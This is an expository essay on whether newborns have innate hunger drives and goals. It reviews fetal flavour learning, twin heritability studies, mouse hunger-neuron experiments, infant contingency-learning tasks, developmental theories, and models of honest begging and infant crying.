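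Names such as "cry-face" describe patterns of muscle movement, and a fetus that makes a cry-face need not be unhappy. Fetuses do seem to distinguish the flavours, but a reaction to one dose doesn't show that they will remember them. *Flavor learning and memory in utero* (Ustun-Elayan, Blissett and colleagues, 2025) looked for memory by comparing the same children's reactions before and after birth, with 14 in the kale group and 18 in the carrot group. *Do Human Fetuses Form Long‐Lasting Chemosensory Memories?* (2026) describes a follow-up to age three. It began with 34 fetuses, whose mothers kept taking the capsules at least four days a week until birth, but fewer children remained at the end. Samples this small can detect only large effects.

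Babies also have taste preferences that do not depend on what their mothers ate. *The Development and Public Health Implications of Food Preferences in Children* reports that infants innately like sweet, salty and savoury tastes and reject sour and bitter ones. These reactions are simple enough to occur in newborns who lack a working cerebral cortex. Learned flavours can make one mother's milk more familiar than another's, but none of these studies tested whether a newborn would act to get a carrot flavour.

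### What the twin study measures

Some babies are hungrier than others from the start. To find out how much of this difference is genetic, researchers used Gemini, a British study of 2,402 families with twins born in 2007. The parents filled in the Baby Eating Behaviour Questionnaire about the months when the twins drank only milk. *Behavioural susceptibility theory* reports a heritability of 72 per cent for satiety responsiveness (how easily a baby gets full) and 59 per cent for food responsiveness (how keen it is to feed).

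Heritability is the share of the variation among people in a population that genetic differences account for. Twin studies estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. In its simplest form the calculation is:

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

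For example, if identical twins' scores correlated at 0.80 and fraternal twins' at 0.44, heritability would be 2 × (0.80 − 0.44), or 72 per cent. The Gemini researchers' model is more elaborate but relies on the same comparison.

This assumes that parents do not treat or describe identical twins as more alike just because they are identical. *Parental Reports of Infant and Child Eating Behaviors* checked part of this in Gemini and found that parents' beliefs about whether their twins were identical did not affect their reports, though the ratings come only from parents.

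Heritability concerns differences between babies, so even a perfect estimate would not show that 72 per cent of a baby's appetite is innate. Sucking, for example, is one of the most plausible examples of an innate behaviour, and almost every healthy newborn does it. But if they all sucked equally well, there would be no variation, and sucking would have no heritability.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a heritable trait must be innate. The philosopher Ned Block illustrated this with earrings. When almost everyone who wore earrings in the United States was a woman, the genetic difference between women and men accounted for most of the variation in who wore them. Wearing earrings was therefore highly heritable, but nobody was born with a tendency to do it. Similarly, genes might make milk taste better to some babies, who then learn to feed more eagerly, so their eagerness would be heritable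 even though it was learned.

In another British study, of 5,435 pairs of ten-year-old twins, heritability was 63 per cent for satiety responsiveness and 75 per cent for enjoyment of food. These estimates are about as high as those for babies who have only had milk, even though ten-year-olds have learned a great deal about food. So we can't conclude from high heritability in infancy that learning has yet to begin.

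Low heritability also needs careful interpretation. *Emotional over- and under-eating in early childhood are learned not inherited* used Gemini twin data on five-year-olds to study children who eat more or less when upset. If family surroundings explain most of the differences between them, learning is a good explanation, but the twin comparison alone doesn't show what the children learned or how.

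### Hunger neurons and the calls of isolated pups

Researchers can look for an innate drive more directly by recording the nerve cells that produce hunger. In adult mice, cells in the hypothalamus called AgRP neurons become active when the animal is short of food. Activating these cells makes a well-fed mouse eat. Destroying them causes an adult mouse to starve soon afterward, but doesn't have this effect in newborns.

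In *Functional ontogeny of hypothalamic Agrp neurons in neonatal mouse behaviors*, Zimmer, Fonseca and colleagues (2019) studied Agrp neurons in ten-day-old mouse pups, which still live on their mother's milk. Going without milk did not activate the neurons, and drinking it did not reduce their activity. They became active soon after the experimenters took a pup out of the nest, and their activity fell quickly when the pup rejoined its littermates. Warmth and sucking without getting milk each reduced the response to isolation.

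The neurons also affected the pups' calls. An isolated mouse pup makes ultrasonic cries that bring its mother to it. Pups whose AgRP neurons could not release GABA, a chemical nerve cells use to signal, called less when alone. When Zimmer and colleagues increased the neurons' activity, pups called more but did not drink more milk.

The cells that make an adult mouse eat make a pup call for its mother, who provides warmth and company as well as food. If a baby's cry worked in the same way, people would often be wrong to call it a cry for milk. According to Science Connected Magazine's *New Evidence Links Hunger Neurons to Social Needs in Early Life*, a 2025 study by Iyilikci and colleagues found that these cells respond to isolation in young mice but not in adults. *Erratic Maternal Care Induces Avoidant-Like Attachment Deficits in a Mouse Model* (2025) reports that putting eight-day-old pups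 with a female "aunt" cut their calls by about 70 per cent.

Isolation is hard to separate from hunger, however, because a pup away from its mother also gets no milk. *Neonatal Maternal Deprivation Response and Developmental Changes in Gene Expression* cites an experiment in which eight-day-old pups spent eight hours without their mother. An injection of glucose lowered their level of a stress hormone by 60 per cent, which means that much of their apparent distress at separation was a response to lack of energy.

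Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct Neural Representations of Hunger and Thirst in Neonatal Mice*, held isolation and warmth constant across groups of mouse pups. They kept the pups, which were about a week old, in a warm chamber for 16 hours and fed them through a thin tube into the gullet. Some pups got milk. Some got slightly salty water, which left them starved but not dehydrated. Others got milk and then an injection of strong salt solution, which made them thirsty. Only starvation activated the region that contains the AgRP neurons, and most of the active cells there appeared to be AgRP neurons. Thirst activated other regions.

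So these neurons do respond to a lack of food, at least a severe one. Zimmer and colleagues may have seen no such response because their pups had gone without milk for less time. The mice in the Wang study had never consumed food and water separately, so they could not have learned to tell hunger from thirst by finding that food ends one and water the other. This is good evidence for two distinct innate drives, or at least for the brain states such drives depend on.

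Their effects on behaviour were less consistent. Starved pups attached to an anaesthetised mother no sooner than fed ones, probably because most pups in every group attached immediately after so long alone. Pups that were both starved and dehydrated drank more than pups that were fed or only dehydrated, and starvation alone had nearly the same effect. When Wang and colleagues used light to activate the AgRP neurons in pups that had not been isolated for long, the pups attached more readily and drank more. Activating thirst neurons did not have this effect. The journal version (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds recordings in which the mother's arrival increased brain activity in starved and dehydrated pups, and feeding then suppressed it.

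The finding that light made pups drink more conflicts with what Zimmer and colleagues saw when they activated the same neurons. The two teams used different methods and pups of different ages, so the disagreement is unresolved. But both results fit the idea that the neurons make a pup seek its mother and can also drive feeding when the pup is extremely hungry.

Even an unlearned drive may need neural activity to develop. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers find evidence that the hunger hormone leptin can direct neural* (2024) describes work by Richard Simerly's lab, which silenced AgRP neurons in young mice during a critical period. The lab found that the wiring of feeding circuits depends partly on how active these neurons are after birth. The mouse doesn't learn these circuits, but its surroundings could still influence how they form.

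### A reflex, a reward, a drive or a goal

The movements of rooting, sucking and crying are the most likely to be innate. But they can't be all that is innate, because a fixed reflex would work the same way whether the stomach was empty or full, and milk in the stomach made Moore's day-old mice slower to attach to the nipple.

Some sensitivity to reward must also be innate, whatever the experiments show. An animal can learn to value a new smell that accompanies something it already finds rewarding, but it can't learn its first reward this way. Sweet taste and the brain's own opioids are plausible starting points. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which newborn rats received dynorphin, one of these opioids, along with an artificial nipple, and later attached to the nipple more readily. A newborn can therefore learn to approach something without any reduction in its need for energy.

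The evidence for an innate drive is good in mice and mixed in rats, since hunger changes how a day-old mouse attaches to the nipple but not how a rat pup does. The human evidence is mainly behavioural. For example, infants under two months drink more formula when it is weaker. This may be partly learned, because the infants in the trial had weeks to adjust. Human newborns have more developed brains than mouse pups, so their hunger circuits may start working earlier, but the mouse experiments can't establish this.

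An innate goal is much harder to find. Until they are about two weeks old, rats choose a dry nipple as often as one that gives milk. A pup that wanted milk should soon learn to prefer the nipple that supplies it. The citral pups also would not suck from an unwashed mother, whose nipples any normal newborn rat would have taken. If they were born wanting milk, the desire did not help them recognise where to get it.

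A defender of innate desire could reply that the pups wanted milk but failed to recognise its source. There would then have to be evidence of the desire other than which nipple the pups take, and their indifference to dry nipples would still need explaining. It would be more plausible to say that a young rat wants to suckle, or to be close to its mother, and gets milk without yet aiming at it. Mouse pups that call when alone and fall quiet in company fit that description quite well. Their calls don't establish a desire, though, because a drive that switches on in isolation and off on contact would produce the same calls.

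## Whether newborns act for a goal

To show that a mouse pup or a baby has a goal, researchers need a test that it would fail if it had only drives, reflexes and habits. Psychologists have such a test for rats and children, but the youngest children in the main studies were 14 months old. The evidence for newborns is only indirect, and comes from how they move their hands, what they look at and what they will suck to get.

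### The two-part test

The test for goal-directed action has two parts: the action must depend on what the agent expects it to bring about, and on how much the agent values that outcome now. A woman who goes to the kitchen for a biscuit passes both parts, because she would stay in her chair if she remembered that the tin was empty or if she had just eaten six biscuits.

A habit depends on the situation in which the behaviour was rewarded before, not on a current goal. A man who has moved house may find himself driving to his old address after work, although he wants nothing there. A reflex doesn't even need past reward. People keep blinking at a puff of air after they know it is harmless.

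Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested whether rats press a lever to get food or out of habit. The rats earned one food by pressing the lever and received a second food regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave them an aversion to one of the foods, away from the lever. When the rats could press the lever again, now without getting any food, they pressed less if the aversion was to the food they had earned by pressing. Adams (1982) later found that rats passed this test after 100 rewarded presses but failed it after 500. The same movement can therefore start as a goal-directed action and become a habit.

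| Kind of behaviour | If it stops bringing the outcome | If the outcome loses its value |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Continues whenever the trigger occurs | Continues, unless the bodily state that changed the value also weakens the reflex |
| Habit | Continues for a while, then fades | Continues until the creature acts and meets the unwanted outcome |
| Goal-directed action | Stops once the creature knows that the link has gone | Drops at once |

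The exception for reflexes makes the test hard to apply to hunger. Experimenters have stopped newborns' hunger behaviour by inflating a balloon in the stomach, and started it again by letting the air out. So when a baby stops rooting and sucking after a feed, she may no longer value milk, or the behaviour may be a reflex that depends on how stretched her stomach is.

A better test, like the one Lopez and colleagues gave their rats, uses two actions with different outcomes and lowers the value of only one outcome. A baby who had simply become sleepier or less vigorous would do less of both actions.

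### Bringing a hand to the mouth

In *Goal directedness and decision making in infants* (2009), Kenward, Folke and colleagues point out that psychologists use "goal directed" in two senses. The term can describe controlling a movement towards a physical target, such as closing a hand on a cup. It can also describe deciding to reach for the cup, which combines a desire for a drink with the knowledge that the cup contains one. Kenward and colleagues accept that newborns are goal directed in the first sense, but leave open whether they are in the second.

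Much of the newborn evidence concerns the first sense. In *The effects of hunger on hand-mouth coordination in newborn infants*, Lew and Butterworth (1995) compared the spontaneous hand movements of 18 babies, all a week old or younger, before and after a feed. In an earlier thesis on the same question, Lew (1992) filmed infants from two directions at right angles so that she could analyse each movement in detail.

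About the same proportion of the babies' touches to the face landed on the mouth before and after feeding. Before feeding, babies opened their mouths more often ahead of a touch to the mouth than ahead of a touch elsewhere on the face, but after feeding this difference was no longer significant. McNally and colleagues summarise the result more strongly, saying that babies opened their mouths ahead of hand-to-mouth contact only before feeding, whereas Lew and Butterworth report a difference in frequency in their abstract.

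A baby who opens her mouth before her hand arrives seems to anticipate it, which is more than a reflex response to touch. The link with hunger suggests that the movement is part of feeding. However, her hand has never given her milk. If she were bringing it to her mouth to get milk, the movement should fade as she learned that it doesn't work, and we would also expect a hungry baby to aim for her mouth more often. Perhaps she wants something to suck instead, which her hand does provide. The experiment can't distinguish such a desire from an innate coordination that hunger strengthens.

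Work on fetuses supports the idea that hand-to-mouth coordination is innate or develops very early. *Newborns' early attuning to hand‐to‐mouth coordinated actions* (Addabbo, Roberti and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which fetuses moved their hands differently depending on which part of the face they were about to touch. As pregnancy progressed, a larger proportion of touches to the mouth also came after a mouth movement. Since fetuses are presumably not hungry, these movements are unlikely to begin as an attempt to relieve hunger, though they may later become part of feeding.

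*Eye-Hand-Mouth Coordination in the Human Newborn*, a systematic review from 2017, describes newborns' coordination of eye, hand and mouth as goal-directed and guided by sight. Sight can't be essential if fetuses do something similar in the womb. "Goal-directed" here means only that the movement has a target.

To study what newborns watch, Addabbo and colleagues showed 36 babies, on average just under two days old, two videos side by side. In one, a woman moved her thumb to her mouth, and in the other she moved it to her chin. For half of the babies, the woman opened her mouth before the thumb arrived. For the others, the researchers edited the videos so that her mouth stayed closed.

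Babies who saw an open mouth looked at the thumb going to the mouth for an average of 78 seconds and at the thumb going to the chin for 52 seconds. Fourteen of these 18 babies looked longer at the thumb going to the mouth. For babies who saw a closed mouth, the averages were 58 and 61 seconds, which is no real difference. So the babies weren't just attracted to that path of movement or that part of the face.

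Addabbo and colleagues suggest that the babies preferred the action that matched their own experience of opening their mouths and then feeling a hand arrive. They also allow for a simpler explanation, that a hand moving towards an open mouth is striking to see. Even if the first explanation is right, the babies could recognise a familiar sequence without understanding that the woman had a goal. Recognising it also doesn't show that a baby has a goal when she moves her own hand. It would be useful to know whether babies who often put their hands in their mouths show a stronger preference, since a quarter of the mothers said they had seldom or never seen their newborns do it.

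### What newborns will suck for

Researchers can use sucking to study what newborns do to get something. Lewis (1990), in *The Development of Intentionality and the Role of Consciousness*, describes a three-day-old attached to a device that delivers sweet fluid whenever the infant sucks at a certain rate. Within a few minutes, the infant changes how it sucks and gets the fluid.

Newborns will also adjust their sucking to hear a particular voice. In *Of Human Bonding*, Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer (1980) gave ten babies in their first three days a nipple that supplied no milk. Babies normally pause between bursts of sucking. For five of the babies, pausing longer than usual played a recording of their mother's voice, and pausing for less time played another woman's voice. For the other five, this was reversed. Eight of the ten babies changed the length of their pauses in the direction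 that played their mother's voice.

The two groups had to change their sucking in opposite ways to get the same reward. If the mother's voice had merely excited or calmed the babies, all of them should have sucked faster or all of them more slowly. So the babies must have been sensitive to the link between their sucking and the voice.

But they could have been sensitive to the link without acting on knowledge of it, because reinforcement, the process by which a reward strengthens whatever came just before it, also depends on the link. If a rewarding voice follows long pauses, long pauses will become more common even in a baby who doesn't know that she is causing anything. The experiment shows that newborns can learn from the consequences of what they do, but not whether they would stop if they no longer wanted those consequences.

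If a newborn can change the rhythm of her sucking to hear a voice, she can probably also learn during her first feeds which ways of sucking bring milk faster. Such learning would fit Matthen's second definition of desire, but it would fit equally well with Butlin's view that hunger is a drive.

### A mobile tied to a foot

By two or three months, babies can stay awake and attentive for longer experiments. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* (Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2019) reviews many that use a procedure developed by Carolyn Rovee-Collier. An infant lies in a crib under a mobile, and the experimenter ties a ribbon from the mobile to one of the infant's legs or arms, so that moving the limb moves the mobile. The researchers compare how much the infant moves with and without the ribbon, and they usually take a movement rate of at least 150 per cent of the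 starting rate as a sign of learning.

Infants remember what they learn in this way. At two months, they still respond to the mobile a day later, and at three months a week later. Seeing the mobile again can restore the memory after they seem to have lost it, even if they don't practise the movement. The memory is quite specific. Two-month-olds don't respond a day later if more than one of the objects on the mobile has been replaced. They might expect only the original mobile to move, or the sight of it might have become a trigger for kicking.

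A baby who knew that her left arm worked the mobile would presumably move that arm. According to Jacquey and colleagues, Watanabe and Taga found that when they connected one arm to the mobile, two-month-olds moved all four limbs more, three-month-olds moved both arms more, and four-month-olds moved only the connected arm more. When a leg was connected instead, three-month-olds still moved their whole bodies. This suggests that infants first learn that moving has an effect, and only later learn which movement causes it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because adults learning a new skill also tense muscles they don't need.

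Lewis reports a different result. He and his colleagues attached a string to the wrists of infants aged two, four, six and eight months. Each pull briefly turned on a picture of a smiling baby and the *Sesame Street* theme song. Infants in a comparison group saw and heard these just as often but could not control them. Only the infants with control pulled more. Even at eight weeks, the increase was in the arm attached to the string, and the other arm moved less. The two research groups used different rewards and apparatus, which may explain the conflict.

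After three minutes, the experimenters disconnected the string for two minutes. The infants pulled 154 per cent more than while it was working, and their expressions changed from joyful to what coders classed as angry. When the experimenters reconnected the string, the infants pulled less and their joyful expressions returned. Two-month-olds showed the same pattern as eight-month-olds.

Lewis thinks that a simple habit can't account for this, because a habit might persist without reward but shouldn't get stronger. He compares the baby to an adult who loses a coin in a payphone and bangs the machine. The adult expected a call, and the baby seems to have expected the picture. A defender of reinforcement can reply that animals commonly respond more for a short time when a reward stops, and that frustration could strengthen a habit even if the baby has no thought of what it used to achieve. Lewis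 admits that a mechanistic account could explain his findings, but he regards the extra assumption about frustration as a weakness.

### The moment of discovery

Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, studied the mobile task again, using motion-capture cameras. They tested 16 infants aged three to four months. In each session, the mobile was still for two minutes, and then an experimenter turned it for two minutes regardless of what the baby did. Next, for up to six minutes, two ribbons connected one of the baby's feet to a sensor, so that harder kicks turned the mobile faster. For the last two minutes, the foot was disconnected and the mobile was still.

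Babies' foot movement dropped by 34 per cent while the experimenter was turning the mobile. They would have been expected to move more if a moving mobile simply stimulated them to kick. Their movement stayed low in the first minute after the ribbons were attached, when the foot travelled 6.4 metres on average. The average was 10.1 metres in each baby's most active minute with the ribbons on, and 10.3 metres a minute after the researchers removed them.

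One infant, number 104, shows how this happened. At first he froze whenever the mobile moved. Once his foot controlled it, he repeatedly moved for about three seconds, setting the mobile going, then froze for about three and a half seconds until it stopped. Sloan and colleagues argue that these pauses gave him evidence that he was moving the mobile, because if he had kicked without stopping, he could not have ruled out another cause. After about 95 seconds his rate of movement nearly doubled. Later, he settled on short, fast kicks that turned the mobile about twice each time.

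To find such moments, Sloan and colleagues calculated when each baby's rate of movement rose most steeply. Among babies whose movement had increased to at least 150 per cent, the steepest rise came early, midway or late in the session. The early group had the biggest average increase, 281 per cent, compared with 175 and 151 per cent for the other two groups. The researchers interpret an early, sharp rise as the point at which a baby discovers that "I can make things happen". They compare it to a phase transition, a sudden change of state like water freezing, and reject reinforcement as an explanation.

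A sceptic could answer several of their arguments. An event that makes a baby go still can also be rewarding, just as a toddler who goes quiet when a cartoon comes on will still press a button to get another one. We would also expect a reinforced habit to produce the continued kicking after the ribbons came off, and Lewis's infants pulled even harder in a similar situation. Because every baby went through the phases in the same order, growing restlessness may explain some of the increase.

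The method of finding a moment of discovery has its own weakness, because any uneven record of movement has a steepest point. A sharp rise is better evidence than a gentle one, but with 16 babies or fewer split into three groups, the groups could easily look different in another sample. Some babies became more variable before the change, as theories of phase transitions usually predict, and others became steadier. Sloan and colleagues offer an explanation for each pattern, which makes their account harder to test.

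Computer models also show that a sudden change can happen without awareness. *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy* (2023) describes a simulation in which a limb and a mobile influence each other. As one setting increases, the system jumps from the limb merely pulling the mobile to each amplifying the other's movement. Kelso, one of Sloan's co-authors, had earlier built a similar model with Fuchs and argued that agency comes from this jump. But the simulated limb doesn't discover anything, so a baby whose movements show the same jump may not have discovered anything either. *Artificial intelligence detects awareness of functional relation with the environment* (2024) also bases its claim about awareness on recordings of infants' movements in the mobile task, so it faces the same problem.

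The most persuasive evidence that infant 104 was acting for a goal is that he later found an efficient kick and kept using it. Reinforcement can also refine movements, but it normally needs many repetitions, and he had only a few minutes. His two feet also moved less in step as he learned, which is suggestive too. Other babies who reached the 150 per cent mark showed the same change, while those who did not mostly kept their feet as coordinated as before, or changed only gradually.

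It is less clear how common such learning is. Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *6-Month-Old Infants’ Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm*, note that the mobile procedure has worked well in infants' homes but seems less reliable in laboratories. They replaced the mobile with stimulation on the wrists of six-month-olds, hoping the infants could more easily show what they had noticed.

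Infants may also notice a link between their movements and what they sense without being able to control those movements. *Infants in Control* (Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier research concentrated on how infants respond to such links and neglected whether they have control. The study used an eye tracker to test 45 infants aged six to ten months. A plain surface covered a picture on a screen, and the surface disappeared wherever the infant looked. Babies control their eyes much earlier than their hands, so this is a fairer test of control than kicking. Bednarski and colleagues regard the results as evidence of agency at this age. A version for newborns would be harder to make because newborns see poorly, though the babies in Addabbo's study did look longer at one video than another.

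### When the reward loses its value

None of these experiments changed how much the infant wanted the reward once the infant had learned how to get it. Klossek, Russell and Dickinson (2008) tested such a change with children aged about one and a half to four. The children learned to touch two pictures on a screen, each of which played clips from a different cartoon series. The experimenters then showed clips from one series repeatedly until the novelty wore off. When the pictures reappeared, touching them no longer played any clips. Children aged about two and over mostly touched the picture that had played the series they had not just watched repeatedly.

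Jacquey and colleagues conclude from this study that children under two can't yet select the action that leads to the outcome they want. The exact age is uncertain, because the youngest group ranged from 16 to 27 months and included some two-year-olds. The repeated clips seem to have lost their appeal for younger children too, since children from 18 months upwards preferred the cartoon they had seen less once touching the pictures played cartoons again. Perhaps the youngest had to see the old cartoon again before they changed what they did, which would resemble incentive learning in rats.

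Kenward and colleagues raised the value of an outcome instead of lowering it. Children learned to press a button to get an object out of a box, and the experimenters then made the object more valuable to some of them. Later the object disappeared. Two-year-olds in that group were more likely than other two-year-olds to press the button to try to get it back. At 14 and 19 months, the change in value made no difference.

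Across the two studies, children first clearly passed the test at about two years old. If passing were necessary for having goals, a one-year-old who fetches a stool to reach a biscuit would have none, which is hard to accept. Kenward and colleagues give three possible reasons why the younger children failed. They may not have learned exactly what the button did, or they may not have come to want the object more. The third possibility, and the only one that is a failure of decision-making, is that they had both the knowledge and the desire but didn't combine them when deciding what to do.

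A later experiment with the cartoon task, involving 42 children aged three and four, gives a stronger reason for caution. Half of the children chose between the two pictures on every training trial, while the other half saw one picture at a time. Both groups saw about ten clips from each series. Afterwards, the children who had chosen between pictures favoured the one for the fresher cartoon, while the others touched both about equally. Three-year-olds can act for a goal, so failing the test doesn't show that a child is unable to.

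Adults can also fail the test if they have practised an action long enough for it to become a habit. So a child who fails may only have learned the action in a way that produced a habit, while passing is good evidence that the action is goal-directed. The importance of choice also fits Sloan and colleagues' idea about stillness, because a child who can choose finds out what happens when she touches the other picture, just as infant 104 found out what the mobile did when he stopped moving.

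Infants show signs of acting for a goal earlier on easier tasks. Jacquey and colleagues list studies in which infants of five to six months chose between levers to get an effect, and seven-month-olds pulled a cloth to bring an object within reach. At ten months, infants who had learned that a button played a video seemed to expect the video after pressing it. In another study, 12-month-olds who had learned that two eye movements made two different sounds could produce the right movement when they heard one of the sounds, but seven-month-olds could not. Yet some children between 16 and 20 months still failed to pick the string that was attached to a toy. So children probably don't begin to act for goals at a single age. They seem to do so in some situations well before others, which fits Hurley's idea of islands of practical rationality.

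An experimenter could try to adapt the two-part test for newborns by combining the sucking studies. One rhythm of sucking would bring sweet fluid and another the mother's voice. Once the baby had learned both, the experimenter would let her drink as much of the fluid as she wanted, then see which rhythm she used when neither brought anything. If a full stomach only made her sleepy, she should use both rhythms less. If she cut down only the one that had brought the fluid, she would be acting on what she knew and what she currently wanted. She might first need to taste the fluid on a full stomach, so a single failure would be weak evidence that she was not acting for a goal. It would also be hard to keep a two-day-old awake throughout the test.

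### Three timetables

Theories of development differ about when the first goals appear, partly because they use different standards. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget denied that newborns have intentions. As Lewis explains his view, babies start with innate patterns of action, and when one happens to produce an effect, the effect makes the baby repeat the action. The three-day-old sucking for sweet fluid has acquired a habit imposed from outside, because it does not yet distinguish the sucking as a means from the fluid as an end.

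Piaget thought that by the end of the first year, infants set out to get a particular result and can use a familiar action for a new purpose. For example, a baby who wants a toy that is out of reach pulls the rug under the toy. But children don't form goals and plans without a prompt in front of them until about 15 months or later. Piaget took flexibility as the evidence of intention, meaning that a child can reach one goal in several ways or use one action for several goals.

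Lewis doubts that flexibility is such a good sign of intention. Someone could programme a machine to try several responses until one succeeded, and a person who always puts on the left shoe first may do so from preference, not because the shoes trigger it. He also asks how intention could arise in a creature that begins with none, and why we should need it to explain later behaviour if we can explain similar behaviour in a young infant without it.

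Lewis's solution is to call every goal-directed system intentional, including a leaf turning towards the sun, and to distinguish five levels. At the lowest, which he calls necessity, goals are built into the body, and a newborn intends to suck what is in her mouth. At the second, outside events activate her goals, as when an infant smiles at a face. At the third, she can act to cause such an event, and Lewis thinks his two-month-olds were reaching this level when they pulled the string. At the fourth, she can choose between goals and between ways of reaching them, and at the fifth, she is aware of her own intentions.

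The levels are useful for describing development, but Lewis's definition guarantees that newborns reach the first one. If a leaf has intentions, we can't infer anything from a newborn's intention to suck about whether she wants milk. His objection to Piaget is also weaker than it looks, because new abilities often develop from simpler ones that don't include them. Lewis himself says that consciousness emerges this way, as wetness emerges from hydrogen and oxygen. He would have to explain why intention can't emerge this way too.

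Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares children with other apes, attributes goals to newborns but not to plants. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), he treats an agent as a creature that directs its behaviour towards goals and monitors how well it is doing. In *Agency and Cognitive Development* (2024), he proposes that infants are goal-directed agents from birth, though they can represent only what is actually so. On his account, they become intentional agents at nine to twelve months, when they can imagine possibilities and choose between them. At three or four years, they begin to monitor and regulate their own thinking.

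| Account | At birth | First months | Around one year | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piaget | Innate action patterns, no intention | Repeats actions because of their effects | Sets out to get a result | Plans without a prompt, from about 15 months |
| Lewis | Intention as bodily necessity | Acts to bring events about, in simple tasks from two months | Moving towards a choice of goals and means | Awareness of intentions |
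| Tomasello | Goal-directed agent | Goal-directed agent | Intentional agent, from nine to twelve months | Regulates own thinking, from three or four years |

Piaget and Tomasello both see an important change in the last months of the first year, so they agree more than their labels suggest. Their disagreement about newborns matters less because Piaget's account is compatible with the hand-to-mouth and sucking studies. A baby could coordinate her movements, and learn from their effects, without choosing anything for the sake of its outcome.

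Kenward's second sense of "goal directed" is the one relevant to desire. Existing experiments don't settle whether a two-day-old sucks because she expects milk and wants it now. They do make the later development of goals easier to explain, because a newborn who can learn from the results of her sucking already has a way to find out what her behaviour brings.

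## What a hunger cry tells, and when it becomes a request

In *Emile* (1762), his book on education, Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote that children's first tears are requests, which soon become commands if adults are not careful. In his example, a baby who reaches silently for a distant object thinks he can get it. If he cries while reaching, he knows it is too far away, and he is ordering the object to come or an adult to bring it.

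Rousseau may have been too quick to treat a baby's first tears as requests. A baby requests milk only if she cries in order to get someone to bring it, and there is only indirect evidence that newborns do anything in order to get a result. Her cry could be a reflex of distress, like a wince, which happens whether or not anyone is there. It could also be a signal that evolved because adults respond to it, which the baby need not know. A mouse pup's ultrasonic calls bring its mother in the same way.

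After some weeks or months, crying could become a learned act that the baby repeats because it has brought milk before. Finally, it could be a message she sends so that someone will understand what she wants. A single cry can fit several of these descriptions, just as laughter is a reflex, a signal, and something people learn to use on purpose.

### How begging can be honest

Young animals can misuse a signal that brings them food. Young birds beg by gaping, stretching and calling, and a chick that exaggerated its hunger could get more food than its parents would otherwise give it. If every chick exaggerated, parents would do better to ignore begging. In 1991 the biologist Charles Godfray proposed that begging can still reflect how needy a chick is, because begging itself reduces the chick's fitness.

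Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, set out the mathematics. With Godfray's numbers, a chick that receives an amount of food z improves its prospects by

gain = 1 − e^(−cz)

where c is the chick's condition. A chick in good condition has a high c and gets most of the possible benefit from a small meal. Each unit of food costs the parent 0.08, because it leaves less for future offspring. Parent and chick share half their genes, as do full siblings, so the parent gives the chick's gain half weight, and the chick gives half weight to the parent's loss. It follows that the parent does best to give ln(6.25c)/c units of food, while the chick does best to receive ln(25c)/c.

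Suppose a hungry chick has c = 1 and a well-fed one has c = 3. The parent wants to give them 1.83 and 0.98 units, but they want 3.22 and 1.44. The parent can't see how hungry a chick is, so suppose it gives 1.83 units to any chick that begs and 0.98 to any that doesn't. If begging itself does a chick no harm, the hungry chick comes out 0.182 ahead by begging and the well-fed one 0.015 ahead, even after allowing for the harm to future siblings. Both will therefore beg, and the parent can't learn from their begging which one is hungry.

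Now suppose begging subtracts 0.05 from a chick's gain, perhaps because it uses energy or may attract a predator. The well-fed chick would lose by begging, so it keeps quiet. The hungry chick still gains, because the extra food is worth much more to it. The parent can therefore rely on begging as a signal of hunger.

In Godfray's full model, chicks can be in any condition and can beg at any intensity, so begging has to reduce a chick's fitness enough to deter even slight exaggeration. At equilibrium, the chick's fitness loss is 1.5 times the parent's loss from providing the extra food. If the well-fed chick is the least needy one possible and doesn't beg, the hungry chick loses about 0.10. The model shows that honest begging can be stable once it exists, but not that it has to evolve, because there is another stable outcome in which chicks don't beg and parents feed them all the same amount.

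Godfray assumed that begging at a given intensity reduces every chick's fitness by the same amount. When Számadó and colleagues dropped this assumption, they found that begging can be honest at infinitely many levels of fitness loss, including some at which certain chicks gain fitness from the begging itself. The penalty for exaggerating keeps a signal honest, and an honest signaller may never incur it, just as passengers with tickets are never fined for travelling without one.

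This helps reconcile the theory with studies of birds, which have found little evidence that begging does chicks much harm. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* is a recent example.

An honest signal can still be imprecise. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, measured how much starling chicks' begging reveals about the time since their last meal. They filmed 24 wild broods and also tested chicks in a laboratory 30, 60 and 90 minutes after feeding. In the wild, hungrier chicks stretched higher and begged sooner than their nestmates. But knowing a chick's posture and calls reduced uncertainty about the time since its last meal by less than 5 per cent. Chicks tended to go quickly to the most intense posture and then relax, so the display did little more than distinguish very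 hungry chicks from recently fed ones.

### Does human crying fit?

Soltis (2004), in *The signal functions of early infant crying*, reviewed whether human crying evolved as a signal of this kind and concluded that infants' cries are largely adaptations for keeping carers close and getting care. He found no strong evidence that different causes produce distinct cries, but thought that crying could be a graded signal, which changes with the degree of distress. When a baby is in pain, for example, nervous arousal tightens the vocal cords and raises the pitch of the cry.

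Much of Soltis's review concerns why some babies cry far more than others. Crying increases over the first few months in every society, and he treats colic, or excessive crying, as the upper end of this normal increase. He considers three explanations. Babies who cry a lot might be honestly signalling a greater need. They might be manipulating their parents, in the biological sense of getting more from them than it is in the parents' interest to give. Or they might be showing their vigour, because a weak baby can't cry loudly for long, and parents in harsh conditions have sometimes abandoned babies who seemed unlikely to live.

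Soltis thought that none of these had strong support but that the evidence fitted vigour best. If he is right, Godfray's model doesn't fit excessive crying, because the babies who cry most should be in good condition rather than poor. *Infant colic* (2004), a reply published with the review, argued for manipulation instead, on the grounds that colic has no clear downside for the baby and that babies with and without it don't differ in condition. The first argument is weaker now that theorists accept that honest signals can have little downside. The second is stronger, since crying can't signal a difference in condition that doesn't exist.

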